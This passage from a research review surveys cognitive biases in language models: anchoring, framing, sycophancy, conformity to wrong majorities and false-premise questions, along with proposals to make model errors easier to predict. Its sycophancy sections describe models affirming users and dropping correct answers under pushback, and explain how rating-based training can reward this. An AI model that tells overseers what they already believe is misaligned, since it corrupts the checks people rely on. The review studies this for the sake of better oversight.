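The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the bias had no real effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. Kraishan corrects the p-values for testing six biases at once, and only anchoring and framing have values below .05. An anchor pulled answers toward itself by about a sixth of the scale, and did so in every model. A change of frame moved answers by a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment also had negative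 averages in all seven models, but the scores varied too much between scenarios to rule out chance. Kraishan classifies availability bias as absent.

The main limitation is that each bias was tested with only five scenarios. Using more models and more calls gives a better estimate of how models respond to those five, but little evidence of how they would respond to a sixth. Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios alone would not produce the same sign in all seven models. But all the models answered the same scenarios, so an odd feature in one scenario that favoured the reversed answer could have swayed every model in the same way. The agreement does show that the reversals are not peculiar to one company's training.

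The large score for loss aversion may also count a defensible answer as a bias. Kraishan suggests that the models may be choosing whichever option has the highest average payoff, and notes that doing so would produce this reversal on these scenarios. The score measures bias only if the two versions of a scenario differ in nothing that should affect the choice. If calculating payoffs leads to different answers, the versions differ in something relevant.

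Kraishan's results also conflict with two other studies. Malberg and colleagues, who wrote the scenarios, found mostly human-like shifts across 20 older models. Kraishan tested newer models, used only a few of the original items and averaged ten answers where Malberg and colleagues took one. Kraishan can't say which of these differences matters. The conflict with Bini and colleagues is sharper, because they found models' preferences becoming more human, while Kraishan's models reversed the framing effect. Bini and colleagues used well-known questions and put both parts in the same prompt, whereas Kraishan used unfamiliar scenarios and separate calls. Someone would have to give the same questions to both generations of models to find out whether the newer training or the difference in method explains the result.

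### Longer reasoning and a one-line instruction

Kraishan designed the experiment to test whether longer reasoning reduces bias, as deliberation is supposed to do in people, and found that it did not. Ignoring direction, GPT-5.1's answers shifted by an average of 0.299 of the scale with reasoning on and 0.243 with it off. In all four families, the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its non-reasoning partner, but the average difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance.

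Kraishan also asked for different amounts of reasoning, with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and recorded how much each model used. The limits had little effect on the amount of reasoning. Claude averaged between 437 and 620 tokens, GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Within the range each model used, more reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias, and in Claude and GPT-5.1 it moved the scores slightly further from the human direction. The results don't cover reasoning beyond about 3,400 tokens, and a model that reasons for much longer might behave differently.

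For the anchoring scenarios, Kraishan added a line telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five scenarios, though not in all seven models, and the p-value was .057. With so few scenarios, even perfect agreement isn't conclusive, because five coins all land the same way up about 6 percent of the time. The average fall was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect. Kraishan contrasts this with reasoning, which did not lower anchoring at all, but an experiment of this size could fail to detect a fall of 0.015 from reasoning too.

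### Newer models and more questions

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang used 20 to 90 independent items or scenarios per bias and published the hypotheses in advance. The results fit a mixed pattern, but the reversals are much smaller than those Kraishan found.

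Base-rate neglect was almost absent. In a typical problem, 1 percent of cases have some condition, and a test detects 90 percent of those but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the rest. Someone who ignored the base rate would put the chance that a positive result is correct near 90 percent. Bayes' rule gives

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

or about 8 percent, and the models' answers were close to the correct values. Jhang wrote the scenarios for the study, so the models can't have memorised them, though the method for solving them is in every statistics textbook.

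Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who learn how something turned out to overstate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Jhang found a slight reversal of this bias in GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini. Jhang told the models the outcome of an everyday story, then asked them to set it aside and say how likely it had been. They gave lower probabilities than when they had not seen the outcome. When Jhang dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points, so the reversal may come partly from the model overcorrecting when asked to ignore the outcome. Jhang had planned to test only for the human direction and so reports the reversal only as a descriptive finding.

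Jhang also looked for status quo bias, which Wynes, Shah and Milardović had found in chatbots' climate advice. Jhang told the models that the "status quo" label was random and that switching cost nothing. With these prompts, no model reliably preferred the existing option, though advice from an informed adviser still changed their answers. This suggests that models in other studies may take the word "existing" as a sign that somebody had reasons for the policy, although it doesn't prove that the bias is absent.

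### What could mislead these tests

Memorised answers to famous problems can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave the models a card puzzle about confirmation bias, in its original form and in a version psychologists wrote to make it easier for people. GPT-4 solved the original in nine runs out of ten and the easier version in six, while Claude 2 solved the original in six and the easier version in four. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but memorisation would produce better results on the original. On a problem about medical tests, however, the easier wording helped GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, as it helps people.

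The opposite effect could explain some of what Bini and colleagues found. Texts about a probability problem usually give the correct answer, but texts about the $1,000 gamble usually report what most people choose. A larger model that remembered more of both would become more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences, without any change in its judgement. Bini and colleagues have some evidence against this. They showed six of the models charts of randomly generated numbers, which no model could have memorised, and asked for forecasts. The smaller models made the human error of overestimating how long each value would persist. The larger ones predicted the next value almost correctly but made the human error when forecasting five steps ahead.

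Even new questions go out of date as newer models become able to answer them. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, checked that the models they tested could not already answer their anchoring questions. When Jhang reused 36 of these questions alongside 24 new ones, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer so many that Jhang dropped the anchoring tests planned for both models.

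Small changes to the format can matter more than the choice of model. When Jhang asked some models for five weighted estimates instead of one, the effect of an irrelevant anchor fell to about a third of its former size in a small Qwen3 model, but grew about fivefold, from a very low level, in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had to remove the standard opening instructions from two versions of Llama 2 because they made the models mostly refuse to answer on ethical grounds. A study that uses only one wording and one format therefore measures the combined effect of model and prompt.

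Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 draft their test questions from human examples, and people then filtered and corrected them. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, which had the second-lowest rate of anchoring among the models. There is no evidence that drafting the questions helped it, but the comparison would be more reliable if none of the tested models had written them. The researchers also selected questions that readily produced anchoring, so their rates don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

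### Whether anchoring shrinks in stronger models

Anchoring is the bias that models most clearly share with people, so it matters whether it will fade as the puzzle errors did. Researchers usually measure it with an index:

A = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

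Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in stronger models. They put 100 questions to eleven models and counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large. The rate was about 60 percent for the smallest model, 27 percent for GPT-4o, 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 percent for a large Qwen3 model with reasoning. They credit reasoning for the low rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. But those models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so Kraishan's comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off is a better test.

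*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) seems to show the opposite. The study asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to predict quantities such as share prices and temperatures, using 62 questions from an experiment with people. Each prompt included either a high or a low hint. The stronger models' answers moved toward the hint more consistently. GPT-3.5 accounted for nine of the 11 shifts in the wrong direction. GPT-4's anchoring index averaged 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people.

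Much of this conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Lou and Sun measured how consistently the answers moved, and GPT-3.5's answers were erratic. But a weaker model can be less predictable and still be more strongly anchored, and GPT-3.5's shifts were often larger than those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On one question, the two hints were 28 units apart, and the average answers differed by 22.5 in GPT-3.5, 7.3 in GPT-4 and 3.8 in GPT-4o.

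The hints were also useful. Some gave last week's high or low price, and others gave a named forecaster's prediction, which all three models followed closely. A sensible person would use such information too. Huang and colleagues included questions with a plainly irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. GPT-4o was anchored on 13 percent of these, compared with 37 percent of the questions that first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. Some of the anchoring that seems to persist in strong models is therefore a reasonable use of hints.

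Whether a model has already learned the answer may matter even more. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a test of gpt-oss-120b on general knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. On general knowledge, the median index was exactly zero, as the model recalled its answer and the anchor made no difference. On invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. People fall in between, at about 0.49, and are anchored even on things they partly know. A model that switches between ignoring the anchor and copying it has a pattern of its own, even though its average over a mixed set of questions could be close to the human one. Copying may be defensible when the quantity is invented, since the anchor is then the only information available. The paper acknowledges that separating bias from sensible use of a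 hint would require questions about which the model has partial knowledge.

This would explain why anchoring seems to shrink in some studies and persist in others. Stronger models know more facts, so they should do better on questions with a known answer, such as those about pelicans. Kraishan still found anchoring in every model on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as next week's share price or the right advertising budget. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 knew few enough of the answers to pass Jhang's screening, yet numbers that the prompt described as random barely affected its estimates. A strong model may discount a number when the prompt makes clear that the number is worthless, and the budget scenarios included no such warning.

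### The dispute over the name

Torrielli (2024), in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, argues that models can't have cognitive biases because they have no cognition. On this account, a model reproduces statistical patterns in its training text, and the errors people notice are "language bias" from that text. Hagendorff and colleagues use psychological terms but say that they write of a model's "intuition" only for brevity and don't mean to equate it with human intuition.

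The objection matters in practice because people who see a human bias's name may expect the model's bias to behave like the human one, for instance that deliberation will help. Kraishan tested that expectation and found no support for it. A reviewer who takes the name literally may also look only for the human error and miss a shift in the opposite direction, which is what Kraishan means by the wrong checklist.

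However, Torrielli's alternative name, "language bias", has the same weakness as "cognitive bias" because it also implies a theory about what causes the errors. If a model's errors came directly from human text, they should go in the same direction as human errors, but the reversed framing effect does not. Human text alone also doesn't explain why OpenAI's models stopped making the puzzle errors within a single generation.

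*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* treats anchoring as a failure of robustness, in which an irrelevant number can make a wrong answer more competitive even when the model has learned the right one. An overseer can measure this effect, whatever its cause, by removing the number and asking again. The cause matters when the overseer wants to predict untested errors. For such predictions, the human bias of the same name is a reasonable guide to anchoring but, on Kraishan's evidence, a misleading one for framing.

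## Models that agree with the user or the majority

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt or affirm the user's view regardless of its merit. It affects oversight more directly than anchoring or framing does, because the overseer's own belief skews the answer. An inflated price quote in a file can mislead a model no matter who asks the question, but a sycophantic model errs toward what the person checking it already believes, which makes the error hard for that person to notice.

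The model's agreement then loses value as evidence. Suppose a reviewer is 60 percent sure that a contract clause is invalid, and asks a model that is right about such clauses 90 percent of the time. If the model judges independently, its agreement should raise the reviewer's confidence to 93 percent. Now suppose the reviewer mentions the suspicion first, and that in half the cases where the model would have disagreed, it goes along with the reviewer instead. It will agree 95 percent of the time when the reviewer is right and 55 percent of the time when the reviewer is wrong. Bayes' rule gives

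0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.72

so the same "yes" now justifies only 72 percent confidence. If the model always went along, the answer would stay at 60 percent and the reviewer would have learned nothing. Disagreement keeps its full value in this example, since the model still disagrees nine times as often when the reviewer is wrong as when the reviewer is right. It just happens less often.

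### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with the people who rate a model's answers. If they tend to prefer answers that match their own views, their ratings will contain that preference. Developers can't collect a human rating for every answer during training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. It gives each answer a score r, and developers commonly fit the scores so that

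P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model will then score agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for differing from its earlier version. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If e^r is 1.5 times as large for an answer that agrees and β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that used to agree half the time will then agree 98 percent of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree almost always.

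Real training stops well short of this ideal, and raters also care about accuracy. If raters notice errors and penalize them more than they reward agreement, the model should learn to contradict the raters. So the explanation predicts the most sycophancy where raters can't tell who is right, or where the question has no checkable answer.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues provided the best-known evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In existing rating data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful and more agreeable.

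People still seem to prefer replies that affirm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Participants rated affirming replies as higher in quality than critical ones, placed more trust in the models that gave them, and were more inclined to use those models again. This supports the first step of the explanation. Outsiders can't easily check the later steps in commercial models, because developers seldom release their ratings or reward models. Training on tasks with checkable answers should weaken the effect in code and math, but not in advice.

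If the explanation is right, sycophancy does not fit either side of the dispute about inheritance very well. It would come from human judgement, but from what people like to hear rather than how they behave, so the model could end up more agreeable than the people who trained it.

### Affirming what users have done

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. An LLM judge classified whether each answer affirmed the user's action.

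This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user in 39 percent of cases, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. The models also affirmed 51 percent of the Reddit posters, compared with zero for people, and 47 percent of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49. Reading the figure as a ratio would understate the result for advice, where the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

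The Reddit rate is zero partly because the researchers picked only posts where the forum's verdict had gone against the poster, though some commenters may well have taken the poster's side. The rates for advice and harmful acts also leave out answers that took no clear position. For advice, the median model's rate is based on 885 of 3,027 answers, so the share of all requests that the models endorsed is much smaller than the reported rate.

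The experiments then measured how affirmation affects users. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read either an affirming or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. People who got the affirming version felt more "in the right" than those who got the critical one, by 62, 43 and 25 percent respectively, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. A warmer tone made no difference, and neither did saying that the reply came from a person instead of an AI.

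There was no comparison group without a reply, so some of the gap may come from the critical replies persuading people they were wrong. A quarrel with a friend is also very different from checking software. But the effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and overseers usually consult a model for an outside opinion.

### Giving up a correct answer

Models are much harder to sway on plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3 percent of its responses and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1 percent. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 1.5 percent, and Claude 3.5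 Sonnet did so in four of 5,000 responses (0.08 percent). These rates may overstate agreement, because the researchers also counted a response as affirming when it rejected the claim but introduced another significant falsehood.

Repetition did affect the weakest model, GPT-3.5, which affirmed three of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time, sometimes switching back and forth. According to *Study*, a University of Arizona news release about the same work, four of the models corrected all of their errors when shown them again in a new conversation. Those models could evidently recognise the falsehoods, so the errors came from the conversation rather than a lack of knowledge. The researchers also tried 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, but mostly because it replied with sarcasm that they couldn't reliably interpret.

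Models are more likely to change an answer when a user objects to it than when a user repeats a falsehood. *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, tested 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), all 15 gave up a significant share of those answers when challenged, mostly at the first objection. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four models on 237 questions from China's nursing exam, and they changed between 32 and 36 percent of their answers after one challenge.

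A model is sometimes right to change its answer after an objection, since people who object are often correct, but it should drop its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. Over three rounds of challenges on the nursing exam, GPT-4o changed 41 answers from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, though it had many more right answers to lose. Given its final score of 143, it must have started with about 166 right answers and 71 wrong ones, so it lost right answers and corrected wrong ones at about the same rate, a quarter of each. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.0 Pro did slightly better, losing 21 percent of its right answers and correcting 31 percent of its wrong ones.

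Patients put similar pressure on a model when they arrive with a diagnosis in mind. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o-mini play patients based on 1,273 medical licensing questions. Some patients described their case neutrally, while others insisted on a wrong diagnosis and stressed the symptoms that fitted it. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

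| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with a patient who prefers a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25 percent accuracy is no better than guessing among four options. The stronger models lost far less accuracy, but all six models are now old, and the study doesn't show how current ones would do.

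Zuo and colleagues attribute the losses to conformity, partly because more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's preferred diagnosis. This is weak evidence, because each question had three wrong options, so about a third of random errors would match anyway, and the researchers had deliberately given the patients the most plausible wrong option. The fall in accuracy is more convincing, but the models learned about the case only from the patient, so the patient's slanted account could have caused it as well as the patient's stated opinion. The account still contained much of what the models needed. When a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the same conversations and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points in most cases, although o1-mini may just have been better at medicine.

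A model could also pick up a user's way of thinking without adopting a particular conclusion. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested this with nine biases and scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection. They gave eight models each scenario with no earlier user message, a neutral one, or one that expressed a bias. Compared with no message, the biased message increased the average size of the model's own biases in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

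Most of this increase had nothing to do with the user's bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average bias rose from 0.350 with no earlier message to 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. Users who showed a given bias were also no more likely to bring out that bias in the model than any other bias. The scores don't record direction, so they can't show whether a model moved toward the user. Still, the result gives no sign that a model picks up anchoring or loss aversion from its user. For an overseer, stating a conclusion is probably a greater risk than reasoning badly in front of the model.

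### A false assumption inside the question

A user can also mislead a model by asking a question that assumes something false, even without expressing an opinion or pushing back. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, distinguish this from sycophancy because the model is reasoning from a false premise rather than giving way to social pressure. They call it a framing effect, though it is closer to the effect of a leading question than to the classic framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost.

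Their benchmark turns 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics into more than 54,000 questions. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed and asks which office to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts". The facts of the case stay the same while the wording of the question changes. A leading question might be "Is this a consumer question?", while a neutral one would list four categories to choose from.

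On the multiple-choice questions, nine open models averaged between 55 and 62 percent correct with neutral wording. When the question named the right answer, they scored between 70 and 90 percent. With misleading wording, they scored between 48 and 62 percent, and seven of the nine did worse than with neutral wording. Few answers stayed correct across every rewording. On the yes-or-no questions, which also came in negated forms such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", no model got every version of even one case right.

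Accuracy depended heavily on where the misleading part appeared. It ranged from 28 to 61 percent when the question itself named a wrong answer. When the question came with a misleading reason, accuracy was between 67 and 85 percent, higher than with neutral wording. This doesn't show that misleading reasons are harmless, because in the yes-or-no example that Kim and colleagues print, the question with the misleading reason still names the right category, which probably helped the models.

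The benchmark also does not fully separate the effect of a false assumption from that of social pressure. Someone who asks "Is this a consumer question?" may well think it is, and a sycophantic model could respond to that hint. A general tendency to answer "yes" would have a similar effect, and most of the models did better when the correct answer was "yes".

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested only one small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 falsehoods, each worded in five ways. The question and the request to correct any mistake stayed the same. When the wording presupposed the falsehood, the model answered wrongly 18 times. With the other wordings, it made between one and four errors. If pressure to agree were the main cause, stating a falsehood openly should have led to at least as many errors as presupposing it.

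The two problems can add up. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes researchers asking chatbots about a film's "scene with the Hitler reference" whether or not the film had one. The chatbots often claimed that such a scene existed, and a follow-up nudge increased their agreement with the false claim by 28 percent. Presuppositions may be harder for an overseer to guard against than pushback. People generally know when they are arguing with a model, but a reviewer who asks "Why does this function fail on empty input?" may not realise that the question assumes the function fails.

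### A unanimous wrong majority

People also give up correct answers under pressure, as Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s. Asch seated one volunteer with several people secretly following his instructions, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but on most of the 18 trials the others named the same wrong line. The volunteers went along about 32 percent of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 percent. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) adds that a majority of three was enough for the full effect, and that even volunteers who never gave in often explained unprompted why they disagreed.

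Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models a text version of the line task and eight sets of questions on knowledge and logic. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly alone, this time placing wrong answers from seven invented participants above each question. The models switched to the majority's answer 13.3 percent of the time, and 6.7 percent when told to write out their reasoning. Some of the switching may come from lucky guesses rather than conformity in Asch's sense, since a model that first guessed a multiple-choice answer correctly would pass the screening but have little basis for keeping that answer. Consistent with this, each model switched most on the kinds of question that models found hardest.

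Models also differed from people in how they responded to an ally. When one of the seven answers was correct, the average switching rate stayed about the same, at 14.1 percent. Among models with 27 billion parameters or more, the rate fell gradually as correct answers were added, while smaller models mostly kept switching until the correct answers were close to a majority. The models seem to respond more to how many answers agree than to having an ally.

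Current commercial models also conform, but not to every answer a group gives. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a blank in ten sentences, 100 times each. They then asked the models to choose between two words, first without other answers and then after telling them that up to ten other participants had all chosen the word the model chose less often. If the model had already used both words to fill the blank, its choice of the less favoured one rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 points with ten. For words the model had never used, the rise with ten participants was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and zero if it was far.

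Psychologists distinguish two reasons why people follow a group: they take the others' answers as information, or they want to fit in. Asch chose an obvious task so that the first reason would hardly apply. Words with a distant meaning are the nearest equivalent here, and no model moved toward one by more than two points. The models moved most between words they already treated as acceptable, where someone else's choice is a sensible tiebreaker. This resembles using others' answers as information far more than wanting to fit in. The pattern could still mislead a reviewer, because most disputed judgements are between plausible answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also warn that a series of small, plausible suggestions could lead a model to a conclusion it would have rejected outright.

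Soffer and colleagues think that rewarding models for agreeing with people explains sycophancy but not conformity to a majority. Ratings reward a model for pleasing the user, not other participants. A model trained to please people should also follow human majorities most closely, but models switched to the wrong answers more often when the prompt attributed them to other AI assistants (17.4 percent) than when it attributed them to humans (11.8 percent). The rate without labels was 13.3 percent, not reliably different from the rate for humans. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" affected switching, which was 16.4 percent when the answers came from the model's own group and 4.2 percent when they came from the other. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned this from human text, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

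Their argument makes training on ratings an unlikely source of the group effects, but it applies less to the 13.3 percent. A model that learned to agree with users might also agree with other confident speakers in a prompt, particularly if it treats unlabelled participants as human. All 12 models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the tendency was there before. Running the same questions on the pretrained versions would help settle this, as it did for the certainty effect and belief bias.

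## The case that human-like errors make oversight easier

If models make the same kinds of mistake as people, overseers can check them with existing methods. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, list some of these methods. Casinos rotate dealers because people who do one task for too long start to make mistakes. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts also exist to catch familiar kinds of human error.

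Bookkeepers can find errors faster because they know which mistakes are common. A clerk enters every transaction in two accounts, so a slip in one of them leaves the totals unequal. Swapping two neighbouring digits, such as writing 450 for 540, always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a bookkeeper who finds a gap of 90 looks for swapped digits first. A random wrong entry would also leave the totals unequal, but it would take longer to find.

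According to Schneier and Sanders, people tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and their mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often recognize when they don't know something and say so. Schneier and Sanders thought the language models of early 2025 lacked these patterns. The models' errors seemed to be spread randomly across subjects, and the models were as confident when wrong as when right. A reviewer who cannot predict where errors will occur has to check everything.

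Later evidence supports the point about confidence better than the point about randomness. In a test described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give a researcher's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated how likely it was to succeed at a task, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. In *SciPredict* (2026), models that tried to predict the results of scientific experiments were more accurate on questions that human experts judged easier and more feasible, but the models' confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The experts' sense of difficulty was a useful guide to where the models would err in that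 case. Newer models also appear to err more systematically than older ones.

### Training models toward intelligible mistakes

Schneier and Sanders want researchers to train models to make more human-like errors, as well as design new checks for machine errors. Developers could penalise a model more for mistakes that people find unintelligible than for mistakes they can follow, in addition to rewarding answers that raters like.

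Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, have a similar aim but would use different data. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising simple chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for the board but often filled it with invalid positions, whereas a novice programmer would at least have checked that the app served its purpose. Mineault and colleagues think models fail in such alien ways because they learn from what people write and not from the thinking behind it. They propose training on records of that thinking, such as eye movements, people's spoken commentary as they solve a problem, and brain activity. They say systems trained this way should "fail better" because people could anticipate and correct the failures. Nobody has yet tested this by training a general-purpose model on such records.

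Neither proposal clearly separates intelligible mistakes from detectable ones. A mistake is detectable if people can tell it is a mistake, and intelligible if, once they know, they can see how it came about. Advice to put glue on a pizza is easy to detect as a mistake but hard to explain. An estimate that is too close to an old price quote is easy to explain but hard to detect, because it looks like a sound estimate. Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice, so a penalty on strange answers could remove the errors that reviewers catch easily and leave the ones they miss.

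In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) correct a trained model's non-human errors without changing the model. They worked with image classifiers, not language models. They called an error human-like if the classifier mistook one breed of dog for another, and non-human if it mistook a dog for a cat. In medical images, a non-human error meant confusing benign tissue with malignant. Their system adds two small models that use the probabilities the classifier assigns to each answer. One estimates whether the classifier is wrong, and the other whether the error is non-human. If both predictions are positive, the system switches to the most probable answer in the other category, for example from a dog breed to the most probable cat breed.

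| Images | Non-human errors before | Non-human errors after | Human-like errors before | Human-like errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1,843 | 1,702 | 2,437 | 2,435 |
| Skin lesions | 220 | 145 | 94 | 105 |
| Prostate tissue | 191 | 167 | 479 | 487 |

Non-human errors fell by 7.7, 34.1 and 12.6 percent, and overall accuracy rose slightly on all three sets. The skin result is less reassuring than it looks, because the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 153 to 75, while the number of malignant lesions that the system labelled benign rose from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115. The model that detects errors was also weak. Its correlation with the classifier's actual errors was between 0.09 and 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

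Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people make some of these medical errors too, so "non-human" here mostly means severe. Their results show that a system can reduce severe errors without retraining the classifier. No reviewers took part, so it is unknown whether the remaining errors were easier to catch.

### The human generalization function

Overseers also decide which tasks to give a model, usually after seeing only a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form expectations from such answers. Their "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), is a person's belief, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, that f will answer question x correctly.

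To measure how people generalize from a model's answer on one question to its likely performance on another, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from mathematics to law. Most random pairs of questions led nobody to change their estimate, so the researchers used an algorithm to find pairs that would. People generalized in fairly regular ways, and a small language model trained on the judgements could often predict which pairs would change a person's estimate.

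People's generalizations about what a model can do can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that A can do only arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that B can do all of mathematics. With 100 questions of each type, the results would be as follows:

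| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct out of all 300 questions | 100 (33%) | 200 (67%) |
| Questions the user gives the model | 100 | 300 |
| Correct out of those | 100 (100%) | 200 (67%) |

B still gives more right answers in total, so whether it is worse in practice depends on how harmful wrong answers are. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, A is worth 100 to the user and B is worth 200 − 100α, so B is worse whenever α is greater than 1. The user's inference would have been safe about a human mathematician, because a person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. If B's gaps matched human ones, the user would have known where to stop relying on it.

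By the same reasoning, a user should rely on a model only when its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99. Vafa and colleagues used several of these thresholds to score eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. Higher scores are better.

| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
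| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

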